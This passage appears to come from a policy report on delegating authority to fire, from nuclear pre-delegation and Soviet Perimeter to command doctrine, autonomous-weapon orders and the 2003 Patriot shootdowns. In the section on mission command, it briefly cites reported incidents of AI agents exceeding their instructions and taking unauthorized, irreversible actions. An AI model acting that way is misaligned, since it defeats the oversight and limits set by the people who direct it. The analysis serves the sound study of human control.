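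Officials were moving toward the second alternative in 1964. According to notes of Johnson's briefing, the power would go to the vice president and then to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. The vice presidency was vacant at the time, and the Speaker of the House was next in line for the presidency.

Pre-delegation avoids both problems. The commander acts on orders the elected president has already given, so legal authority is never transferred. The arrangement also still works after an attack on Washington and costs almost nothing.

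The main objection is still that a commander who can fire without help can also fire without permission, and no lock can prevent this. Officers may also want to fire before they lose their weapons, whereas a president might accept losing them to keep the war from spreading.

The terms of advance authority are hard to set even if every officer is loyal. Narrow conditions for firing may not cover the attack that comes, while loose ones encourage a commander to interpret them broadly. Making some of the arrangement public helps deter an enemy, but revealing too much shows the enemy how to defeat it. Leaders would also find it hard to take the authority back in a fast-moving war.

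Feaver and Geers find these risks tolerable if commanders act with complete integrity. No American commander ever fired under these permissions, but the conditions for using them never arose, so this record is only weak evidence that the system was safe.

### Air defense and cyber defense

The case for pre-delegation was stronger for air defense than for offensive weapons. An interceptor is useful only during the short time an attacker is within range, so a late decision to fire is useless. Interceptors fired by mistake would explode mainly over the United States or Canada, which would be terrible for people below but would give the Soviet Union less reason to retaliate. An offensive weapon fired by mistake would hit enemy territory and might start a war.

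A human decision is less likely to arrive in time and an error does less harm, and under the earlier model both favor delegation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons reflects similar reasoning, since its senior review requirement exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and ships.

Defensive weapons still caused trouble with allies. Eisenhower became personally involved because the warheads might explode over friendly countries, whose governments would want a say in their use. In 1964, Johnson approved the release of American air-defense warheads to Canadian forces, but only in a surprise attack or at the highest state of alert.

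Feaver and Geers studied this history to see whether pre-delegation would suit cyber operations. The speed and surprise of cyber attacks suggest that it would, as does the technical difficulty of the subject, which few political leaders will master. But even pre-delegation may be too slow, because an attack can do its damage before any officer has examined the evidence. In that case, the need for speed is a reason to delegate to a machine rather than a subordinate. Feaver and Geers conclude that some automation is inevitable, especially in defending networks.

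The victim of a cyberattack often does not know who is responsible. In 2008 malicious code got into the networks of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Investigators suspected a foreign intelligence agency but could not be sure which. The Pentagon responded by banning flash drives. Cyberattacks also do much less harm than nuclear ones, so leaders have less reason to accept the risks of authorising subordinates in advance. Feaver and Geers therefore expect any advance permission to cover mostly defensive measures, such as isolating hostile code.

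Cyber operations usually proceed at human speed, through many steps at which a defender can notice and stop them. This weakens the argument that speed requires automatic action. On this view, the need for automatic action is greatest in the final moments of an attack that nobody caught earlier.

### Locks, letters and Perimeter

Permissive action links, the coded locks on warheads, guard against the opposite danger, that someone will use a weapon without permission. President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, partly because an allied government or an invading army might seize one. The American military had long resisted the locks, fearing that it would lose independence and that a faulty lock would disable a warhead in a crisis. But the locks also made it safer to spread weapons across Europe, which made the weapons harder to destroy and so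 more likely to be available if ordered into use.

Blair said that Strategic Air Command set the codes that unlocked its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, because it worried that crews would not have the real codes when they needed them. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a missile. If Blair was right, officers who disliked the safeguard left the locks in place but made them ineffective.

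Britain relies on letters of last resort. Each new prime minister handwrites one for each of the country's four missile submarines, which carry them in safes. A commander opens the letter only on concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The choices reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, joining an ally's forces and using the commander's own judgment. Unlike under Eisenhower's instructions, the prime minister can order restraint, and the commander does not know in advance what the letter contains. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. The crew can launch without a code from shore, so Britain too depends on the crew's discipline to prevent an unauthorised launch.

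The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system for a nuclear attack that left the leadership unable to give orders. The system could send up rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Former Soviet insiders have disagreed about whether a person had to approve launching those rockets. Varfolomei Korobushin, once a senior officer in the missile forces, described the system as automatic to an American interviewer in 1992. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Perimeter, said that officers in a deep bunker made the final decision. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* supports Yarynich and reports that Soviet leaders considered but rejected a fully automatic version.

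The evidence favors Yarynich's account, but it doesn't show how much the officers in the bunker could decide for themselves. If their orders were to launch whenever the sensor readings and the silence from Moscow met the set conditions, they were mostly confirming what the machines had detected. Yarynich also saw a benefit in the system, because leaders who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning was real.

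| Arrangement | Who can fire if the leaders are gone | What guards against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| American pre-delegation | Senior commanders | Written conditions and personal integrity |
| Coded locks | Anyone who has both the weapon and the code | The lock, until someone gets past it |
| British letter | Submarine commander and crew | Sealed instructions and discipline |
| Perimeter | Officers in a bunker, on the better-supported account | Activation in advance, sensors and the officers themselves |

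### Why some states delegate early

Smaller nuclear powers have to decide when in a crisis to let their forces fire. Arceneaux's first comparison of India and Pakistan found that the threats each country faced explained this decision less well than its civil-military relations did. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019) adds South Africa and interviews with officials from all three countries, and gives threats a larger role. The most important factor is whether a state faces an enemy with stronger conventional forces, followed by how much its rulers fear being overthrown. The independence of its military becomes decisive only when neither danger is severe.

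India's stronger army gives Pakistan a reason to have nuclear weapons ready early in a war, while coups, terrorism and extremism make it risky to leave them ready in peacetime. Pakistan's compromise is to withhold the authority to fire in peacetime but hand it over early in a crisis. Arceneaux classes India as conventionally secure and politically stable, so the deciding factor there is the military's limited independence, which lets civilians keep control until late in a crisis. Given the size of China's forces, India's conventional security is open to question.

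South Africa's white-minority government feared for its survival at home and kept very tight control of its nuclear weapons, although it trusted and depended on its generals. The generals had at first opposed the nuclear program because it might take money from ordinary weapons. General Constand Viljoen, who led the armed forces in the early 1980s, said that "you don't win a revolutionary war with a nuclear bomb". As fighting in Angola grew, the military asked for long-range missiles and 14 warheads of one type, when the government had planned only seven, but President P. W. Botha refused.

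Three countries are too few to prove a theory with three causes, and officials have reasons to describe their own systems as safe. Still, the South African case counts against the idea that leaders delegate whenever they trust their officers. Pakistan's case suggests that fear of a quick defeat is a stronger motive than trust, and a state with this fear may also be tempted to trust software it would otherwise tightly restrict.

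### AI and the decision to launch

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon would not make the same commitment for other weapons. When it issued its revised directive on autonomous weapons three months later, the drafters had deliberately left that phrase out.

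In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, urged China and Russia to make the same promise and said that Britain and France had already made similar ones (OODA Loop, *US Official Urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*, 2024). That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese security experts have since proposed building on that agreement with nuclear-style safeguards for military AI (The News International, *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI*, 2026).

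Governments have done little to make the principle binding. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm peace research institute, found no dedicated framework for governing AI in nuclear systems. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (November 2026) said governments have found it fairly easy to disavow launch by algorithm but have not formally renounced it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, sees a growing consensus but no agreed definitions and no means of holding anyone to account. Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, and to adopt technical "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

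AI is moving into the work that surrounds the decision to use nuclear weapons. In March 2026, the commander of American nuclear forces said that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, which includes interpreting vast streams of data (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). A president still makes the decision when software has interpreted the warning and assembled the options. The American wording of 2022 covers some of this work, and much more than a principle limited to the decision itself would, because it includes actions that inform the president.

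States have promised human control most clearly for nuclear weapons, where a single error would do the most harm. That fits the earlier model, in which states don't delegate a decision if an error would be harmful enough. But a country whose missile submarines can survive a first strike also gives up little by promising not to let a machine decide, because it can usually wait for a person to do so.

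Eisenhower feared that American forces would be unable to retaliate, so he gave up some control, but only to people. Soviet leaders had the same fear and the means to automate retaliation. If Hoffman's account is right, they still left the final decision to officers in a bunker. This is the best evidence in the nuclear record that governments resist letting a machine make that decision, because Soviet leaders held back despite a strong reason to automate. Such reluctance may not extend to a drone whose worst likely mistake is destroying the wrong truck.

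## What command doctrine requires before a commander delegates

Armed forces routinely delegate smaller decisions to kill, and have doctrine for doing so. Mission command, the US Navy's command by negation, and weapons control status each let a subordinate attack a target without asking first. People who want to give AI weapons the same freedom often argue that this would only extend a familiar permission to a new recipient.

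### Mission command

Under mission command, the superior states the purpose and limits, and the subordinate decides how to act. Suppose a brigade commander tells a battalion to keep the enemy from crossing a river until noon on Thursday so that the rest of the division can withdraw. The order forbids firing into a nearby town and allows the battalion to lose its forward positions, but the battalion decides where to place its guns. If the enemy starts crossing three miles upstream, the battalion moves there without asking, because the purpose hasn't changed.

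The Prussian army developed this approach in the nineteenth century as *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) credits much of this to Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, who faced battlefields too large for one person to direct. Moltke issued general directives instead of detailed orders and encouraged subordinates to think for themselves. NATO has since adopted mission command as its overall philosophy, although Western armies differ considerably in how they apply it, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026).

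The superior must explain the intent, settle who is responsible for what, set rules and constraints, and monitor progress. Intent covers the purpose, the method and the end state, and under Australian doctrine, mission command is impossible without it. The same doctrine makes initiative a duty, so a battalion commander who watched the enemy cross the river upstream and did nothing would have failed in that duty. The superior can withdraw authority by issuing a new order or by replacing the subordinate.

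### Command by negation

The US Navy adopted command by negation in the 1980s. Task force commanders had traditionally coordinated battles centrally, but early-warning aircraft, seabed listening arrays and satellites began to supply more information than one officer could handle. The Navy therefore let captains act on their own initiative. A captain reports an intended action, adds "UNODIR" ("unless otherwise directed"), and goes ahead if nobody objects.

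The superior assigns responsibilities and follows the reports, while the captain decides what to do and when. The superior can veto a particular action, which withdraws permission for it. This takes less of the superior's attention, but because silence counts as consent, the captain may mistake a radio failure for approval. A captain's decision can also be sensible locally but escalate a wider crisis.

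Supervised autonomy works similarly, because the weapon attacks unless the person watching stops it. The main difference is how much notice the supervisor gets. A captain announces a plan before acting, whereas the operator of a gun that shoots at incoming missiles may have only seconds to object.

### Weapons control status

Air-defense crews have little time to announce anything before firing, so their commanders give them one of three standing orders. Under weapons hold, a crew may fire only in self-defense or on a specific order. Under weapons tight, it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under weapons free, it may fire at any target it has not positively identified as friendly.

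The commander chooses a status to suit the mission, the threat and the surroundings, and may give neighboring units different statuses. The crew decides whether a particular object meets the rule and whether to shoot. The commander withdraws authority by announcing a stricter status.

The main difference between weapons tight and weapons free is that only weapons free lets a battery fire at an aircraft that nobody can identify. The law of war still applies, so a crew at weapons free may not shoot down an aircraft it has good reason to think is an airliner.

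| Arrangement | Who sets the limits | What the subordinate decides | How authority ends | If contact fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission command | The superior, through intent and constraints | How to achieve the purpose | New order or replacement | Subordinate keeps pursuing the purpose |
| Command by negation | The superior, by assigning responsibilities | What to do and when | Veto | Silence looks like consent |
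| Weapons control status | The commander responsible for the unit | Whether a target meets the rule, and whether to fire | Stricter status | Crew follows its last status or a standing rule for lost contact |

### What made delegation acceptable

Commanders were willing to delegate in these ways because they had some idea of what their subordinates would do, much of it from shared training. General Hans von Seeckt, who took command of the German army in the early 1920s, tested its methods in frequent, realistic exercises, and the army put great emphasis on educating its officers. A superior who has watched a captain in many exercises can make a fair guess about how he will act in the next one.

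Subordinates also understood the purpose of the order, knew its limits and reported back, so a superior could discover a bad decision and correct it. Anyone who broke the rules could be punished. In Australian doctrine, a commander holds responsibility and accountability together with authority, and a subordinate who fires outside the limits can also be disciplined.

These conditions can partly substitute for one another. A Prussian general far from headquarters could not report quickly, so his training and understanding of the purpose mattered more. A navy captain in constant contact can manage with less of both because superiors can veto a decision in time. An air-defense crew needs little knowledge of the wider plan if the identification rule is clear. Nuclear pre-delegation had to work when nobody could report to the president, so it depended heavily on the integrity of a few commanders.

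### Better communications bring decisions back up

Simonetti and Tripodi worry that modern networks will end mission command. If a squad and a distant headquarters see the same picture, a senior leader can direct the squad in detail, moving soldiers like chess pieces instead of coaching subordinates. Intermediate headquarters may lose their role, and political leaders may start to bypass their staffs' advice. Simonetti and Tripodi describe this as a risk that current command systems already encourage, because engineers build them for detailed control from far away.

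The Navy's experience seems to contradict this, since better information led it to delegate more. Admirals probably delegated because they had more reports than they could pay attention to. If software sorts the reports and shows leaders the one interesting encounter, they will again be tempted to interfere. Command by negation has always carried some of this risk, because it sends a steady flow of reports to people with the power to object.

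Armies therefore seem to have delegated partly because they had to, and senior leaders may take decisions back when they have a good communications link. That counts against the idea that a tradition of mission command will make officers comfortable with autonomous weapons.

Delegating to a machine can also centralize authority within the army. When a headquarters writes a drone's targeting rules, it makes choices that a lieutenant at the front might otherwise have made, so the lieutenant loses authority to the headquarters as well as to the software. A leader who dislikes giving human subordinates discretion under mission command could therefore still favor autonomous weapons.

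### The case for treating a weapon as a subordinate

Commanders already authorize attacks on classes of target in advance. A battery at weapons free may fire at aircraft that nobody had seen when the commander set the status. The American Mind's opinion article *Machines Under Command* proposes using the same statuses for autonomous weapons. Under this proposal, a weapon hunting warships could operate at weapons tight or weapons free in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait with little civilian traffic, while a weapon in downtown Tehran would operate at weapons hold. The commander who set the status would be responsible for the result, as commanders are now.

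The proposal benefits from using vocabulary troops already know, but it doesn't use the terms exactly as they do. Weapons hold normally lets a crew fire in self-defense, while the article uses it to mean that a human must authorize each attack. Someone would have to decide whether a drone with nobody aboard may defend itself. Under the existing system, both the commander who sets the status and the gunner who applies it can be held responsible for a bad shot. Replacing the gunner with software would remove one of those two people.

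In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) borrows a model from medicine. Patients sign advance care directives to say how doctors should treat them once they can no longer decide for themselves. Devitt proposes that a commander sign an "advance control directive" before a weapon goes out of contact or starts acting too fast for anyone to follow. The commander would first work through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts, slowing down fast encounters and speeding up dull ones until a person could judge them properly.

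The directive would describe the weapon, the conditions it needs, and the missions and limits it covers. It would also record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for what, how to recover a damaged machine, and what data the machine must keep. Devitt argues that if using an autonomous weapon is justified at all, such a directive should set out the justification, but does not endorse any particular weapon.

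This is meant to preserve responsibility without constant control. Devitt argues that commanders are morally responsible only if they are free to decide, know the relevant facts and can judge them. A commander whose staff supplied selective information to get a signature would not meet these conditions.

Devitt admits that advance care directives often fail to produce the results that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and patients cannot foresee every case. War is hardly more predictable. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions and that it will keep to the agreement. The restriction is a good reason to keep missions narrow, but the machine's adherence to the agreement is less reassuring, since the battalion at the river succeeded by changing its plan.

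Devitt also expects orders for machines to be more detailed than orders for people, with many possible situations worked out beforehand. Moltke was trying to move away from such orders. Devitt warns about them too, citing the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

Hepworth and colleagues use the phrase "meaningful human command" for something more ambitious. They want the machine to act with disciplined initiative within the commander's intent, much as a human subordinate would. But in their own comparison of machines with the principles of mission command, which draws on earlier work, machines clearly meet only two, competence and risk acceptance. Shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative are rated "yes and no", depending on the setting. Mutual trust is rated a no, because a commander can gain confidence in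 a machine but the machine cannot return it. The yes for risk acceptance looks generous, because the commander still has to accept any risk the software calculates.

### The case against

A machine can follow the words of an order and miss its purpose. A drone told to destroy military vehicles at a bridge until noon on Thursday might circle the empty bridge while the enemy crosses upstream, or attack an armored ambulance that matches the description. In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael (2020), a US Air Force major, argues that mission command is a wise approach for these weapons. But Michael concedes that people are more likely to grasp guidance that is hard to program, and would rather see an officer acknowledge an order than see "a blinking green light".

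Software that can interpret an order in ordinary language may narrow this gap, but it might also do things that nobody ordered. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites published incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions and took unauthorized, irreversible actions. The paper is mostly about commercial and government software, so it is weak evidence about weapons. Still, a subordinate under mission command has to depart from the plan when the purpose requires it, which a simple image classifier can't do. The subordinate also has to stay within the limits while doing so, and a more capable agent may not do that reliably.

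A military cannot court-martial a drone, and a United Nations expert group agreed in 2019 that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires AI systems to "respect the chain of command" and defines that chain as a succession of individuals, so a weapon can carry out the chain's orders but cannot be part of it.

Hepworth and colleagues reply that human decisions always lead up to a weapon's deployment, so a chain of responsibility always exists. That chain helps an investigator decide whom to blame, but the prospect of punishment, which makes human subordinates careful, has no such effect on software. Engineers can correct a fault in every copy of a program, more thoroughly than discipline can correct an army, but usually only after someone has noticed the fault. Devitt adds that a person who has lost the knowledge or power to affect the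 outcome may still be blamed for it, but isn't really responsible. Officers who expect to be in that position have a reason to resist delegation.

A drone out of radio contact also can't get clarification from a commander, whereas a confused lieutenant can call the captain. Lieutenants who are cut off have always had to make decisions alone, and mission command prepares them for this by explaining the purpose of the mission. According to Devitt, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and switch a weapon off in time, which a directive signed before launch cannot provide.

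Michael distinguishes short and long tethers. On a short tether, the weapon works closely with a person who understands the commander's intent and can correct the weapon. On a long tether, programmers have to give the weapon its orders, the commander's intent, the rules of engagement and the logic to judge whether an attack is legal. The less human oversight a weapon has, the more testing it needs before a commander can trust it.

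Some forms of delegation to a subordinate therefore carry over to AI weapons better than others. Weapons control status carries over most easily, because it mainly requires identification, which testers can measure. Command by negation can work if the supervisor has a link to the weapon and enough time to object. Mission command carries over worst, because it requires a subordinate who understands the purpose well enough to depart from the plan. Sending a drone to hunt tanks in a valley is closer to setting a weapons control status for a particular place and time than to mission command.

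### Deveraux's framework

The Pentagon's directive covers how to get approval to develop an autonomous weapon in much more detail than how a commander should use one. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) proposes four requirements to fill this gap: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. The US Army War College published the monograph in January 2026, but the views in it are not Army policy.

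Certification would ensure that planners and operators understand the weapon. They would earn a formal qualification through coursework and graded simulated missions, as the Army's joint fires observers do. One organization, perhaps the Army's artillery or aviation center, would be responsible for doctrine and training.

Rules on authority would specify which commander may release which weapon. A drone that searches deep in enemy territory might need approval from a division or joint task force, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial weapons. Deveraux warns against reserving every decision for the defense secretary or a regional commander, because that would turn a tactical tool into a strategic one that units could seldom use.

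Most restrictions would come from a checklist for each mission. Staff would set flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. They would also have to explain why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon, for instance because communications are poor or the unit has no air support.

Accountability would require units to report and investigate unintended attacks. A shared database, like those the Pentagon keeps for aviation accidents, could help units learn from them. Commanders and operators would not automatically lose their jobs over an accident.

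The framework covers most of the older conditions for delegation, including training, limits, reporting and a responsible person, but it relies entirely on humans to understand intent. Deveraux argues that when a trained and certified staff plans a lawful attack, the planning satisfies the directive's requirement for appropriate human judgment. By that reasoning, the commander's judgment is complete at launch, even if the situation changes an hour later.

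Deveraux also wants the Pentagon to define the "loop" so broadly that no weapon could fall outside human control. Like Horowitz's similar argument, this helps settle who is accountable, but a definition that broad no longer distinguishes a ten-minute mission from a week-long search, so the detail in the checklist is more useful.

A commander can drop some of that detail under pressure. In one of Deveraux's scenarios, a swarm of small drones protects troops from enemy aircraft and drones while an operator supervises it on a tablet. The commander could release the operator from that duty if the unit came under attack or was about to be overrun. That makes tactical sense because the operator may need to fight, but supervision may then stop when the fighting is most confused.

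### One order with four limits

Suppose a brigade expects enemy tanks to enter a valley at dawn and has 20 drones that can search for them. A loose order would let the drones attack any military vehicle in a 60-square-kilometer area for two hours. A tighter order would limit them to 12 square kilometers, the period from 5:00 to 5:40, and tracked armored vehicles, and would require them to turn back on a recall signal.

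The numbers in this example are invented. The drones meet one civilian vehicle per square kilometer every two hours. Under the loose order, the software mistakes one in 10 of these vehicles for a target. If the order limits targets to tracked armor, the error rate falls to one in 40.

| Order | Civilian vehicles met | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Loose order | 60 | 6 |
| Area cut to 12 square kilometers | 12 | 1.2 |
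| Time also cut to 40 minutes | 4 | 0.4 |
| Targets also limited to tracked armor | 4 | 0.1 |

The area limit keeps the drones where the commander has some idea of who is present, but it fails if a drone miscalculates its own position. If the area is very small, the commander has in effect chosen the target, and the software selects which parts of it to hit. American diplomats argued in 2018 that a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex would be comparable to artillery fired at the same place.

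The time limit reduces the risk that the commander's information goes out of date. Some evidence suggests that military leaders care about both limits. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested a small searching weapon, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, but never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux quotes, said leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or mission time grew. Cost also held back searching weapons of that period, so caution may not be the only reason the weapon wasn't fielded.

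Limiting the target type reduces misidentification. The Navy's Captor mine, a Cold War weapon that lay on the seabed and launched a torpedo at passing submarines, did not activate for surface ships. In the valley, the limit protects cars and buses, but not a friendly tank or an enemy crew trying to surrender. It also lets enemy fuel trucks escape. A looser rule can catch the trucks. Deveraux suggests that drones watching an enemy supply route might attack any group of three or more vehicles, but an aid convoy would also fit that description.

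Recall lets a commander respond to changes after launch, such as a ceasefire or a friendly unit entering the valley, but only if the signal gets through. Blycha and colleagues describe a design in which a cancellation takes effect when the link returns, and permission expires automatically at preset limits of area, time and target type. They illustrate it with a fictional search-and-rescue drone and leave lethal weapons to a later paper. In the valley, this design would keep an outdated order from remaining in force for more than 40 minutes, even if every recall signal failed.

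Deveraux reads the Pentagon's existing rule on time and area as requiring something similar, so that a weapon that reaches its limits and can't contact an operator must return to base or destroy itself. The White House memorandum requires controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". A drone out of contact does not appear to meet that definition. The update ordered in June may address the problem, but in November 2026 Blycha and colleagues found no public evidence of whether the Pentagon had issued it.

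These limits restrict where, when and against what a fault shared by all 20 drones can do harm, but even together they don't remove the fault. Each limit also makes the brigade miss some valid targets. If the enemy tanks arrive at 5:45, the drones will already have turned back, and the commander who signs the next day's order will have a reason to extend the time limit.

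## When there is no time for a human decision

The commander in the valley had a night to write the order and could revise it the next day, but a warship's crew may have half a minute between first seeing an anti-ship missile and its impact. Decades ago, armed forces gave machines the authority to fire in such situations, and missile defense is still the strongest case for doing so.

### How much time a ship has

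A missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon until it is close. Radar waves bend slightly in the air, so a radar sees a little farther than an eye at the same height. A standard approximation for the distance at which it first sees a low-flying missile is

d = 4.12(√r + √m)

where d is in kilometers, and r and m are the heights of the radar and the missile in meters. For a radar 20 meters above the water and a missile at 5 meters, d is 27.6 kilometers. A missile flying at 300 meters per second, just below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. One flying at 900 meters per second takes 31 seconds.

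The crew can spend only a little of this time deciding. As an invented example, suppose the radar takes 5 seconds to establish a track and the crew takes 10 seconds to identify the object. The crew wants to destroy the missile at least 4.5 kilometers away, to avoid the debris and leave room for a last shot with a gun. An interceptor that averages 900 meters per second takes 5 seconds to travel that far.

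| Use of the time | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Identification | 10 | 10 |
| Decision | 57 | 6 |
| Interceptor's flight | 5 | 5 |
| Missile's last 4.5 km | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 92 | 31 |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the total time by two-thirds, but it cuts the time left for a decision by nine-tenths, because detection, identification and the interceptor's flight take as long as before.

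The problem is much worse when several missiles arrive at once. If one team handles them in turn and needs 5 seconds for each decision after 10 for identification, it can deal with four of the slower missiles or one of the faster ones. When eight slow missiles or two fast ones arrive together, the team can decide on only half of them in time. That is a q of 0.5 in the earlier model, which is already low enough to favor delegation. A missile about to hit the ship is also a far more valuable target than the model assumed.

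A navy can also gain time by using airborne radar. An aircraft at 8,000 meters could in principle detect the same missile from about 380 kilometers away, which would give the ship 21 minutes at the slower speed. But the aircraft may be elsewhere or its radar may fail, so ships still need a defense that can work with only their own sensors.

### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

The Phalanx gun defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defenses. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it can search, detect, evaluate, track, fire and assess whether it has destroyed the target on its own. The operator can override it even in automatic mode. The gun holds 1,550 rounds and fires at missiles and aircraft at 4,500 rounds a minute, so it runs out after about 21 seconds of continuous fire.

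Leys (2018) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* that crews can set the Phalanx gun to fire without approval because waiting for a sailor's consent could sink the ship. Leys also doubts that giving a supervisor a veto helps much. When events move faster than people can react, the supervisor becomes "at best irrelevant and at worst dangerous", because stopping a correct shot can also be fatal.

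Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, tracks many objects at once and directs long-range missiles. Its crew can make each firing decision themselves, or set criteria in advance and let the software fire at anything that meets them. Setting criteria in advance resembles a weapons control status, which is a standing order on when crews may fire, except that software applies the rule.

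The US Army's Patriot missile batteries defend areas on land. In semi-automatic mode, a battery fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, complains that the automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence how the software handles an attack.

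With all three weapons, the most useful human decision comes before any target appears, when someone chooses the mode. Intervening afterward depends on a person who has watched a quiet screen for hours and must suddenly understand what the machine is doing. A general in charge of Army air defense described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very bad at this kind of supervision, and that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

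### Why armed forces accepted them

The Phalanx gun went to sea in 1980 with little of the controversy that now surrounds drones that search for targets. It defends a ship against something already flying at it, and the missiles it shoots down carry no people. It works at short range, over water the crew has been watching, and airliners don't fly toward warships at a height of 5 meters. The crew is there to switch the gun on and off, so a missed missile would kill the same people who delegated the decision.

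Each of these conditions makes firing more valuable or makes a mistake less likely or less harmful. Other armed forces reached similar conclusions. The *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021) covers weapons from a Russian naval gun to the American THAAD missile defense system. The US Navy has adapted Phalanx for use on land against rockets and mortar shells.

Patriot meets fewer of the conditions. It is a defensive weapon with its crew present, but it shoots much farther than a ship's gun, into airspace that friendly aircraft also use. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly craft would be at that altitude, and a mistaken shot would matter little compared with the rest of a nuclear war. The Army used the same logic in Patriot, which had to distinguish missiles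 from aircraft in crowded airspace.

The Army was cautious at first. When Patriot entered service in 1984, official guidance told units not to use the automatic mode, which was meant for extreme Cold War situations. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles that were too fast for a person to handle step by step, so crews switched to automatic. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and Hawley recalls that the Army came home very pleased with Patriot. It then relied more heavily on the automatic mode while cutting training and the experience level of its crews.

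Hawley warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper and events later proved him right, so he may have a stake in this account, but two official inquiries support much of it. The account also shows how an option meant for emergencies can become a habit. The mode had worked once when it was needed, and the reasons for leaving it off became harder to remember. Nobody had to decide that software was generally better than people at telling friend from enemy.

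### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was looking for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. It had about a minute to decide, and it fired, killing both airmen.

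The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists causes involving both the battery and the aircraft. The descending jet fit the software's description of an anti-radiation missile, which covered types from all over the world when it should have matched the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that might have identified the jet anyway. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only by radio through another battery and could not see the wider air picture.

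Instructors had also taught the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The one-minute deadline applied only if the software had labeled the aircraft correctly. A returning jet would have left plenty of time to question the label, but the crew had learned what it was facing from the same system it was supposed to check.

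The second loss is harder to attribute to a human decision. After the Tornado, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby so that someone would check again before a battery fired, but they left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. On April 2, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a launcher fires if it is ready and has a target. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

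Hawley thinks the interceptor's own seeker picked up the jet because it was nearby. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, treats the reason as unresolved. An Army board concluded that the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In any case, the safeguard that commanders added after the first accident helped cause the second, because they required a human decision without making sure that the person making it knew what was being decided.

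Patriot's defense against missiles was close to perfect. It engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft, a share that Army investigators called unacceptable. Measured against the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew, the error rate was far lower, at about one aircraft shot down per 20,000 sorties. That rate would look excellent in a test, but it still produced two disasters because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

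The board concluded that a largely automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in which Patriot was being used. It called for more operator control, better IFF and protected corridors for returning aircraft. The Air Force, which controlled when Army batteries could fire, went further after the second shootdown and withdrew Patriot units' permission to fire even in self-defense. Every shot then needed specific Air Force authorization. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, and Hawley writes that the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles needed intercepting, so nobody learned what harm the rule might have done. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

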